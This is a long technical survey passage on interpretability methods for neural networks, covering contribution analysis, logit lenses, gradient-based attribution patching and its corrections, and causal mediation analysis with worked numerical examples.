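Cluster analysis, which groups inputs whose hidden activations lie close together, sensibly grouped vowels together, consonants together and silent letters together. But it also put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", even though the network pronounced all four correctly. PCA of the hidden activations also misplaced many exception words. The first three components covered only about 24% of the variation, and the differences that mattered for exceptions were mostly in the other components. Both methods treat all variation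 in hidden activity alike, but the output weights make the output sensitive to some directions and not others.

Bullinaria then looked for those directions with discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, in this case words with a long "i", as in "pint", and words with a short one, as in "give". On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, 160 examples gave a score of 1.0000. But when Bullinaria assigned the same examples to two groups at random, the score was also 1.0000. With 300 hidden units and only 160 points, some direction separates almost any grouping. With all 511 examples, the random groups scored 0.61 and the real groups 0.98, but the direction found for the real groups still failed on new words that the network handled correctly.

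More data and further adjustment didn't solve the problem. Bullinaria adjusted the direction until it classified every item correctly, but the words near the boundary weren't the ones that were borderline for the network. The same procedure could also separate random groups, though not in a network with only 30 hidden units.

How the network separates the two sounds can be calculated directly from its activations and output weights. For each sound, the contributions are the hidden activations multiplied by that sound's output weights. Their sum, minus the threshold, is the number that the network converts into its output. Every word falls on the correct side of the boundary by construction, but its distance from the boundary is informative. The nearest words were exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours, such as "hive", and words with two pronunciations, such as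 "wind". The direction from discriminant analysis was at 113° to the one the network used, where unrelated directions would be at about 90°. In the 30-unit network the angle was 24°.

Probing later ran into the same difficulty, because a probe with enough freedom can learn a distinction that the network never makes. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a check. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict those labels. If probes do well on both tasks, they may be memorising words. Hewitt and Liang therefore reported selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. In the language model ELMo, probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second.

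Control tasks help researchers avoid attributing to the network what the probe itself learned, but even a perfectly selective probe may decode information from a direction that the later weights do not use.

### The same product in a transformer

A transformer's components don't connect to the output one by one, but they all add to the residual stream, and the output weights read the stream at the end. *Direct logit attribution* uses this to split a token's logit among components. Leaving out normalisation, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes the final stream as the original token vector plus the output of every attention and MLP layer. Multiplying each term by the output weights for token y gives

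logit(y) = r_y · h₀ + Σ r_y · (attention outputs) + Σ r_y · (MLP outputs)

where h₀ is the token vector, r_y is the list of output weights for y, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For a single MLP unit with activation a, which writes to the stream along a vector c, the contribution is a × (c · r_y). That is an activation times an outgoing weight, as in Sanger's method. The residual stream plays the part of Shultz and Elman's skipping connections. In the Mary-and-John task, researchers use r_Mary − r_John in place of r_y, so a positive contribution favours the right name. Choosing which name to subtract does the work of the target sign.

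Normalisation complicates this because, just before the output weights, a transformer rescales the stream by a number that depends on all the components together. Suppose one component writes 3 in the direction of the answer, another writes 4 at right angles to it, and normalisation divides by the length of the sum, which is 5. The answer scores 3/5 = 0.6. The second component adds nothing in the answer's direction, but removing it would reduce the length to 3 and raise the score to 1. Its direct effect is therefore −0.4, but direct logit attribution gives it 0 because the method holds the rescaling fixed.

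Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error. They calculated the effect of subtracting each attention head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small, then compared it with the head's attribution. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. When they retrained the model to work with a fixed rescaling, the discrepancy fell to zero and the model's predictions became only slightly worse. These figures are for the logit of one token. The error should usually be smaller for a difference between two logits, because a change of scale changes a number in proportion to its size.

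Contributions also cancel each other out. In a model with 46,080 components, counting single MLP units and single channels of attention heads, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token added up to about twenty times the net total in its favour. Ranked by signed contribution, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net total, while reaching 90% of the sum of absolute contributions took 23,971. Oskin prefers the smaller count as a description of what carries the prediction, but it leaves out thousands of contributions that lower the logit.

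A layer's total contribution can hide the same kind of cancellation. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits each layer's contribution into features. In one example, the final layer contributed only +0.7 logits to the model's preference between two answers. Features for verifying and checking contributed +3.5, but other features, including those for "assume" and similar verbs, together offset most of it.

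Removing a component with a large contribution does tend to have a large effect. In Oskin's model, deleting a component that supplied under 5% of the push towards a token lowered the token's score by about a third of a logit, while deleting one that supplied over 15% lowered it by more than two logits. The correlation between a component's share of the push and the drop in score was 0.60. But removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components together lowered the score by only 42–50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components then computed something different. The software library *reward-lens* applies the same product to models that score responses with a single number. Its contributions add up to the model's score to within rounding error, but its documentation describes the method as "purely observational".

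### The logit lens

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the output weights to the stream partway through the model instead of splitting up the final stream. Apart from the rescaling, it gives each token the sum of all contributions up to that layer, as if that layer were the last. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes direct logit attribution as a generalisation of the logit lens.

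*PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the leading token at a middle layer, and that information the model relies on may never show up as a leading token. The lens also assumes that middle layers store a concept along the same direction as the final layer does. Where they don't, its output looks like noise.

The *tuned lens* is meant to correct for this. It uses a separate linear map, plus a constant, for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) used both lenses to trace how a model got from "best of times" to "worst". With the ordinary lens, relevant activity appeared only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, it appeared six layers earlier, and the paper interprets this earlier activity as the model computing a superlative and its opposite.

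But the tuned lens is itself a kind of probe, so its map may have learned to predict the answer from information that the model hasn't yet turned into an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that the training makes a lens more accurate but less faithful in showing when the model has finished computing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the answer on prompts that required unspoken intermediate steps.

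### Only the direct route counts

Suppose the both-units network has another unit, g, which switches on h1 and h2 but has no direct connection to Y. The contribution of g to Y is 0, but removing g lowers the output from 1 to 0. Contribution analysis and direct logit attribution both miss any effect that passes through another component.

This method can also misdescribe components that act indirectly. Almost anything written to the residual stream raises some tokens' logits a little, even if its main role is to provide input to a later attention head. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues that multiplying such a component's output by the output weights measures a side effect and produces an "illusory" interpretation. If an MLP layer acts through a later head, its output should first be multiplied by that head's weights. Other components affect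 which tokens a later head attends to, and the output weights don't capture that either.

Leaving out indirect effects favours late layers, which have fewer later components through which to affect the output. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half, so the two halves mattered almost equally.

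*DePass* (2025) splits the activations into parts, for example one for each input token, and follows the parts through every layer before multiplying them by the output weights. The products add up exactly to the logit. But the layers in between aren't linear, so the method needs a rule for dividing their outputs among the parts, and an exact total doesn't show that the division is right.

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the *Jacobian lens*, takes indirect routes into account on average. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the stream there changes the final stream, at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix J_ℓ, which they apply before the output weights W:

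lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If J_ℓ leaves the stream unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". To check that the model used such directions, they asked it to think of an item in some category and name it, then swapped the direction for its chosen item with the direction for another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

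Outside comparisons of the Jacobian lens with the logit lens are small and mixed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested both on Minerva-7B, looking for answers that the model held but didn't give. The Jacobian lens found slightly more at every depth, such as 25 against 21 in the later-middle layers. On GPT-2 small, the LessWrong post *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse than the logit lens on the next token at all 11 layers tested, and on the five tokens after that at the one layer checked. The post is weak evidence against the method, because its author, a self-described beginner, fitted the lens on at most 150 sequences, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in early layers.

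## Gradient estimates of what removal would do

Removing a component captures every route by which it affects the output, but takes a new run for each component. Contribution analysis avoids the extra runs but counts only the direct route. Back-propagation can calculate, in a single backward pass, how a tiny change to each component would change the error through all routes. These gradients only estimate the effect of removing a component, because removal is not a tiny change.

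### A gate on every unit

Mozer and Smolensky used gradients to avoid rerunning the whole training set for each unit. They imagined a gate a on every unit's output, so that the total input to unit j (leaving out the bias) becomes

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ yᵢ

When aᵢ = 1, unit i works normally, and when aᵢ = 0, it has no influence on the rest of the network. The unit's relevance is therefore

ρᵢ = E(aᵢ = 0) − E(aᵢ = 1)

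The derivative ∂E/∂aᵢ at aᵢ = 1 gives the rate at which the error changes as the gate starts to close. If that rate stayed the same all the way down, closing the gate completely would change a by −1 and the error by −1 times the derivative. The estimated relevance is then

ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂aᵢ, taken at aᵢ = 1

The gates never move, so the program doesn't need to include them. Back-propagation computes the derivatives in much the same way as it computes the weight changes. The derivatives fluctuated a lot during training, so Mozer and Smolensky used a running average, 0.8 times the old estimate plus 0.2 times the new derivative.

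Mozer and Smolensky tried this on the four-input network described earlier, which needed only input A. The estimates were 0.46 for A and −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02 for B, C and D. A stood out, as it did in the exact scores but not in the weights. But 0.46 is less than a tenth of A's exact score of 5.36, probably because a trained network's outputs are near the ends of their range, where the error rises slowly as the gate starts to close and faster later. The underestimate didn't matter for Mozer and Smolensky's purpose, because they only needed to know which unit to trim next.

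### Why the choice of error function matters

In another test, a network with two hidden units learned to turn its output on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or when all four inputs were off (the exception). A separate hidden unit handled each. By Mozer and Smolensky's count, the rule unit accounted for 15 of the 16 input patterns and the exception unit for one. Over 100 trained networks, the estimated relevance averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

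Those figures use the linear error, Σ|y − d|, where y is the output and d the target. With the squared error, on which the network had trained, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, which is the wrong order. The two derivatives show why:

- Squared error, ½ Σ(y − d)²: ∂E/∂a = Σ (y − d) ∂y/∂a
- Linear error, Σ|y − d|: ∂E/∂a = Σ ±∂y/∂a, with a plus when y is above the target and a minus when it is below

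The squared version multiplies each pattern's effect by the error that remains on it, so patterns the network has learned well hardly count. The network always learned the exception last. Suppose the remaining error is 0.01 on each of the 15 ordinary patterns and 0.2 on the exception, and that closing the relevant gate would change each output at the same rate. Under the squared error, the rule unit then scores 15 × 0.01 = 0.15 and the exception unit scores 0.2, so the rule unit looks less important. Under the linear error, the rule unit scores 15 times as high as the exception unit.

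The problem isn't specific to this task. Closing a gate shrinks all of a unit's outgoing weights together, so

∂E/∂aᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ

Training settles where every ∂E/∂w is zero. At that point, the relevance estimates based on the training error are all exactly zero, even for units whose removal would greatly increase the error. The linear error avoids this problem because training minimised a different quantity.

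The same problem comes up with language models. Researchers sometimes measure the effect of patching by the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from its normal ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this divergence is zero before any patching. Zero is also its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero for every component, which isn't the case for a logit difference.

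### Using the curvature

If the slope of the error is zero, the next thing to look at is its curvature. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, did this for individual weights, with the aim of making networks smaller. For small changes δw in the weights, the change in error is approximately

δE ≈ Σ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, and the h terms are second derivatives, which together form a table known as the Hessian, H. At the end of training the slopes are zero, so the first sum vanishes. Optimal Brain Damage also ignores the last sum, which describes how weights interact. Deleting weight k means changing it by −wₖ, so the estimated damage, or saliency, is

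sₖ = ½ hₖₖ wₖ²

This drops the gate estimate's straight-line assumption. It also drops the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency", which is how LeCun and colleagues summarise the reasoning behind deleting the smallest weights first. A small weight can matter a lot if the error curves steeply around it.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that weights don't interact. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole Hessian:

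s_q = ½ w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq

The denominator is the diagonal entry for weight q of the inverse Hessian. Consider two weights, both equal to 1, with hᵢᵢ = 1 and an interaction term of 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each only 0.095, because it calculates saliency with the other weights adjusted to compensate for the removal. Here, the remaining weight would go from 1 to 1.9.

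The adjustment makes Optimal Brain Surgeon better at shrinking networks. Hassibi and Stork report that, unlike Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size, it always removed the right weights from a network trained on exclusive-or. They also pruned a network for the NETtalk pronunciation task to 1,560 weights, and it generalised better than the original NETtalk network, which had 18,000. But a low score from Optimal Brain Surgeon means that the network could do without a weight once the other weights are adjusted, and the unadjusted network may still depend on it.

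### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied the straight-line estimate to language models. If a component has activation h, and h′ is the value to put in its place, then the estimated change in the behaviour measure M is

estimate = (h′ − h) · ∂M/∂h

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, still define the method this way.

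When the replacement value is zero, attribution patching reduces to the 1988 measure. Its estimate becomes −h · ∂M/∂h. A gate multiplies h by a, so by the chain rule ∂M/∂a = h · ∂M/∂h when a = 1. The estimate therefore equals −∂M/∂a, which is ρ̂ if M is the error. Attribution patching extends this measure to any replacement value, usually one taken from a matched input.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for all the attention heads in GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt. The speedup is larger for individual MLP units because there are more of them. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, with each unit counted once per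 position.

In the example networks, attribution patching with zeros gives the same scores as removing a unit. In the either-unit network, h1 + h2 = 2 on the clean input, which is above the cap of 1, so the slope is 0 and each unit scores 0. In the both-units network, the slope is 1 and each unit scores 1.

The gradient estimate no longer matches the effect of removal for a component further back, such as the unit g that switches on both hidden units, so that h1 = h2 = g. Removing g lowers the output from 1 to 0 in each network. But the either-unit output is min(1, 2g), which is flat at g = 1, so the estimated drop is 0. The both-units output is max(0, 2g − 1), which has a slope of 2 at g = 1, so the estimated drop is 2.

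Nanda recommends using the method to find candidate components, then checking them with exact patching. Missing an important component is then worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the check will correct a false alarm but won't be run on a component the method missed.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for such misses in the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Many were in queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head compares to decide how much weight to give each token. A softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in that token's key makes almost no difference, but a large one can shift that weight to other tokens.

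When only one key changes, its attention weight is the logistic function of its score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If patching lowers the score to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.03. Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, corrects this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

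AtP\*'s other fix deals with effects that cancel out. Suppose a component raises the behaviour measure by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect part by 10%, the total comes out at 0.1, and an important component looks trivial. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which often stops the effects from cancelling. It then averages the absolute values of the results.

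Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives tested, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* did even better. Most of the improvement for attention came from the repair to queries and keys. Blocking layers helped less when results were averaged over many pairs of inputs, because the cancellation tended to be specific to one pair.

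### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients handles saturation more generally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to measure the importance of a network's inputs. The paper illustrates the problem with f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2. The function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and assigns x no importance. The function equals min(1, x), which the either-unit network applies to h1 + h2.

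Their solution is to take the gradient at every point on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and average:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations approximate the integral. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight-line method is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to two variables with identical roles and the same values.

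The example networks show what this does to the scores. As both hidden units rise together from 0 to 1, the either-unit output has a slope of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. In the both-units network it is the other way round. Each unit therefore gets one half in both networks:

| Drop in output on the clean input | Exact removal | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients |
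|---|---|---|---|
| h1, either-unit | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| h1, both-units | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| g, either-unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| g, both-units | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Integrated gradients corrects both errors for g. For h1 and h2, it gives shares of credit that add up to 1, but these shares don't estimate the effect of removing one unit, and they are the same for both networks. If only h1 moved along the path while h2 stayed at 1, the method would recover the exact scores of 0 and 1, but every component would need its own path.

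Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, scores the connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. It averages the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, so all the components change at once. On six tasks, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, always higher than without the averaging. But its errors weren't consistently smaller, and its ranking was closer to the exact one only for roughly the top 50 connections. Across all the connections, its ranking was further from the exact one. The one-half scores above suggest that this is because changing everything together doesn't measure the effect of a single patch.

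EAP-IG was still better at choosing which connections to keep. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits found without averaging preserved none of the model's behaviour until they had 1,000 connections. This was partly because the method underrated the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, a mistake EAP-IG avoided. But on the Mary-and-John task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's behaviour, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 80%.

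### Large changes

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error directly. If patching changes an activation by δ, the error of the straight-line estimate is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H now contains the second derivatives of the behaviour measure with respect to the activation. This is the kind of term that Optimal Brain Damage used, with a patched activation in place of a deleted weight. It grows with the square of the change, which fits Nanda's finding that attribution patching works fairly well for the output of one head and badly for a whole residual stream.

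Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network rather than the component itself. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the unit's own curvature made it worse.

Zhang and Wang instead added the full curvature term, either once or in five smaller steps. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

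| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On Pythia, the change was so large that a single correction overshot. On the factual task, where the corrupted input contained a random word, even five steps removed little of the error. The correction also needs at least two backward passes per head, while patching the head exactly needs one forward pass. Zhang and Wang's work is therefore more useful for explaining the errors than for saving computation.

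### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a prediction back to the inputs. The rest of the formula and the amount of compute stay the same. In the backward pass, RelP treats some quantities that depend on the input as constants, including the number by which normalisation rescales the residual stream and the factor by which an MLP unit's activation function multiplies its input.

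Holding the length fixed can help when a patch changes the direction of the stream more than its length. Suppose the stream goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), normalisation divides it by its length, and the behaviour measure is the first entry minus the second. The measure falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The gradient estimate is only −1, because it extrapolates a change in length that doesn't happen. With the length held fixed, the estimate is exactly −2.

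Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the Mary-and-John one. These are the correlations, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
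| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, it was better than attribution patching but still not close to exact patching. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size.

Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected that relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. The either-unit network is an example. If a single activation function computes min(1, h1 + h2), it multiplies its input of 2 by one half. Treating that factor as constant gives each unit a score of one half. If the network instead computes 1 − max(0, 1 − h1 − h2), the factor is 0 and so are both scores. Exact patching gives the same result for both versions.

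The choice between these methods affects which components researchers study. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of components they selected for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. The sets EAP-IG selected for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

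### Adding a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, adjust the ordinary gradient estimates by measuring their error on a few components. On a single prompt, the errors for different components tend to have the same sign, so the researchers patch a small, varied sample exactly and add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

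With 256 exact measurements per layer on the MLP units of Gemma-2-9B, their average error was 17–26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B it was 14–18% lower, even though they measured only about 1% of the units. The total remaining error in both models was around 1% of the total effect.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the results got worse in eight of nine settings. They also used errors from earlier prompts to correct each attention head's average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75–79% on a factual task but raised it by 52% when Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between names. They had again measured mainly the heads with large estimates, which they think biased the correction.

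## Mediation: how much of an effect passes through a component

Gradient methods estimate the results of activation patching. Activation patching measures an indirect effect, the part of an input's effect on the output that passes through a given component. Geneticists, psychologists and epidemiologists tried to measure indirect effects long before neural network researchers did. The definition they arrived at requires a comparison that researchers can make on a network but not on a person.

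### Multiplying along paths

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path analysis in the 1920s for systems in which every effect is linear. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, uses the example of a school programme T. It may raise a student's exam score Y directly, and it may also get the student to do more homework, M, which is called the mediator:

M = αT + other causes of M

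Y = βT + γM + other causes of Y

The letters α, β and γ are path coefficients. Multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the effect through that path, and adding the effects of all the paths gives the total effect, β + αγ. Suppose the programme adds 2 hours of homework a week, each hour adds 3 points, and the programme adds another 4 points directly. The indirect effect is then 2 × 3 = 6 points, and the total effect is 6 + 4 = 10 points.

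In 1986, the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published an influential test based on this arithmetic. The analyst first regresses the score on the programme alone, which gives the total effect of 10. Adding homework to the regression then gives the programme's effect of 4 among students who do equal amounts of homework. The difference of 6 is the mediated effect, which equals the product of the coefficients.

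The test goes wrong if something unmeasured affects both homework and scores. Suppose motivated students do more homework and would get better scores even without it. Among students who do equal amounts, those outside the programme will tend to be more motivated, because they did the work without the programme's encouragement. The comparison then makes the programme's direct effect look too small and the effect of homework too large. Assigning students to the programme at random doesn't help, because motivation still affects how much homework they do. Kenny and Charles Judd had pointed out the problem in 1981, but the 1986 paper didn't mention it, and Pearl reports that most researchers in psychology and the social sciences then ignored it.

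The statistician Paul Holland took a stricter view of causes in the same year, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". For Holland, something counts as a cause only if somebody could in principle have changed it. A programme that a school can offer or withhold qualifies, but a student's sex doesn't. Mediators are awkward on this view because the definition of an indirect effect depends on setting the mediator. A school can encourage homework, but it can't simply set the amount each student does.

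### When the coefficients aren't constant

Multiplying coefficients also requires each effect to be the same size whatever the other variables are doing. Pearl gives a made-up case where this isn't true. These are the pass rates:

| | Up to 3 hours of homework a week | Over 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 20% | 30% |
| With the programme | 40% | 80% |

The programme raises the share of students who do over 3 hours of homework from 40% to 75%, an increase of 35 percentage points. But the extra homework raises the pass rate by 10 points without the programme and by 40 points with it. The product of the two effects is therefore either 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points or 0.35 × 40 = 14 points, and path analysis gives no reason to prefer either.

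Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, approached the problem by considering what would have happened to each individual. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains their idea with an example in which giving up smoking may affect heart attacks partly through blood pressure. The "pure direct effect" is the effect that giving up would have had if each person's blood pressure had stayed at what it would have been had they kept smoking.

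An indirect effect is harder to define this way, because there is no variable to hold fixed on the direct path. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl defines it by changing only the mediator. Each patient stays untreated but gets the mediator value that the treatment would have produced in that patient.

To write this down, let x be the treatment, or the clean input of a network, and let x′ be no treatment, or the corrupted input. M(x′) is the value the mediator takes under x′. Y(x, M(x′)) is the outcome under x when the mediator is held at that value. There are then four effects:

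total effect = Y(x) − Y(x′)

pure direct effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

natural indirect effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

pure indirect effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

These names follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Pearl calls the fourth quantity the natural indirect effect, so two papers can use the same name for different quantities. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids this ambiguity by calling the third the "total" natural indirect effect and the fourth the "pure" one.

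With VanderWeele's definition, the pure direct effect and the natural indirect effect always add up to the total effect. Pearl objects that this makes the indirect effect redundant, since it is the total effect minus the direct effect. This indirect effect also describes the mediator changing back from its treated value, whereas the other effects describe a change towards treatment.

In the school example, the natural indirect effect is 14 points and the pure indirect effect is 3.5, out of a total of 46. Both products were right, but they measure different things. If the programme stopped affecting homework, its benefit would fall by 14 points, about 30%. If the school achieved the same increase in homework without the programme, it would gain only 3.5 points, under 8% of the total effect. Pearl describes the first as the necessary part of mediation and the second as the sufficient part.

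The gap can be as large as the whole effect. In another of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. Either one alone does nothing, so the pure direct effect (the drug without aspirin) and the pure indirect effect (aspirin without the drug) are both zero. Yet the patient recovers when treated, and the natural indirect effect is the entire recovery. The both-units network has the same structure, with one hidden unit as the drug and the other as the aspirin.

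No experiment on people can directly produce Y(x, M(x′)). A student who has joined the programme would have to do exactly as much homework as they would have done without it, and nobody knows how much that is. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person gets both treatments at different times, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl, researchers then treated these quantities as having no empirical content for nine years, until *Direct and Indirect Effects* gave conditions under which they could be determined from data. Those conditions also rest on assumptions that can't be tested. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) instead redefines direct effects in terms of interventions, which is closer to what Holland wanted.

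### Patching one attention head

In a network, a researcher can compute Y(x, M(x′)) by running the program again. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that this avoids Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference", which is that nobody can see how a patient who took drug A would have done on drug B instead. A researcher can rerun a model on the same sentence. The model also has no equivalent of the students' unmeasured motivation, because every influence on the output is a number the researcher can read.

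For GPT-2 small and the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", activation patching of one attention head works as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with the same number of tokens, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and save the head's output at every token.
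3. Run the clean sentence again. When the computation reaches the head, overwrite its output with the saved one, then let the later layers continue from there.
4. Record the new logit difference and subtract it from the first.

The result is Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)), the head's natural indirect effect on this sentence. Earlier layers and other heads in the same layer still process the clean sentence. Patching the head at only one token shows where in the sentence its output matters. Researchers usually average this effect over many pairs of sentences and often divide by the total effect to get a percentage.

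Interpretability researchers often use "indirect effect" more loosely. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define it as the change in the output when a component's value is replaced by any other, including zero or an average. By that definition, every ablation measures an indirect effect. But the formulas above require M(x′), a value that the component takes on some other input. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, note that an average generally isn't such a value, so mean ablation measures neither VanderWeele's nor Pearl's indirect effect.

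### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, noising, puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Denoising instead runs the model on the corrupted sentence, restores one component to its clean value, and measures how much of the behaviour comes back. This gives Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′), the pure indirect effect.

Here are both tests on the example networks, for h1 and for the earlier unit g that switches on both hidden units:

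| | Noising: drop in output | Denoising: rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| h1, either-unit | 0 | 1 |
| h1, both-units | 1 | 0 |
| g, either-unit | 1 | 1 |
| g, both-units | 1 | 1 |

Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the output when everything else is intact, and denoising tests whether restoring the component is sufficient when everything else is corrupted. In the either-unit network, h1 is sufficient but not necessary, while in the both-units network it is necessary but not sufficient. Both tests give the same result for g because the input affects the output only through g.

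A head that scores highly for denoising restores the right answer in the corrupted run, but it may not be able to produce that answer alone. The corrupted run still contains everything the two sentences have in common, such as the information that a name should come next.

The two tests can disagree just as badly on a real model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran both on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of sentences like the Mary-and-John one, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, had the highest denoising score, 2.58. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, so it ranked twelfth on that test.

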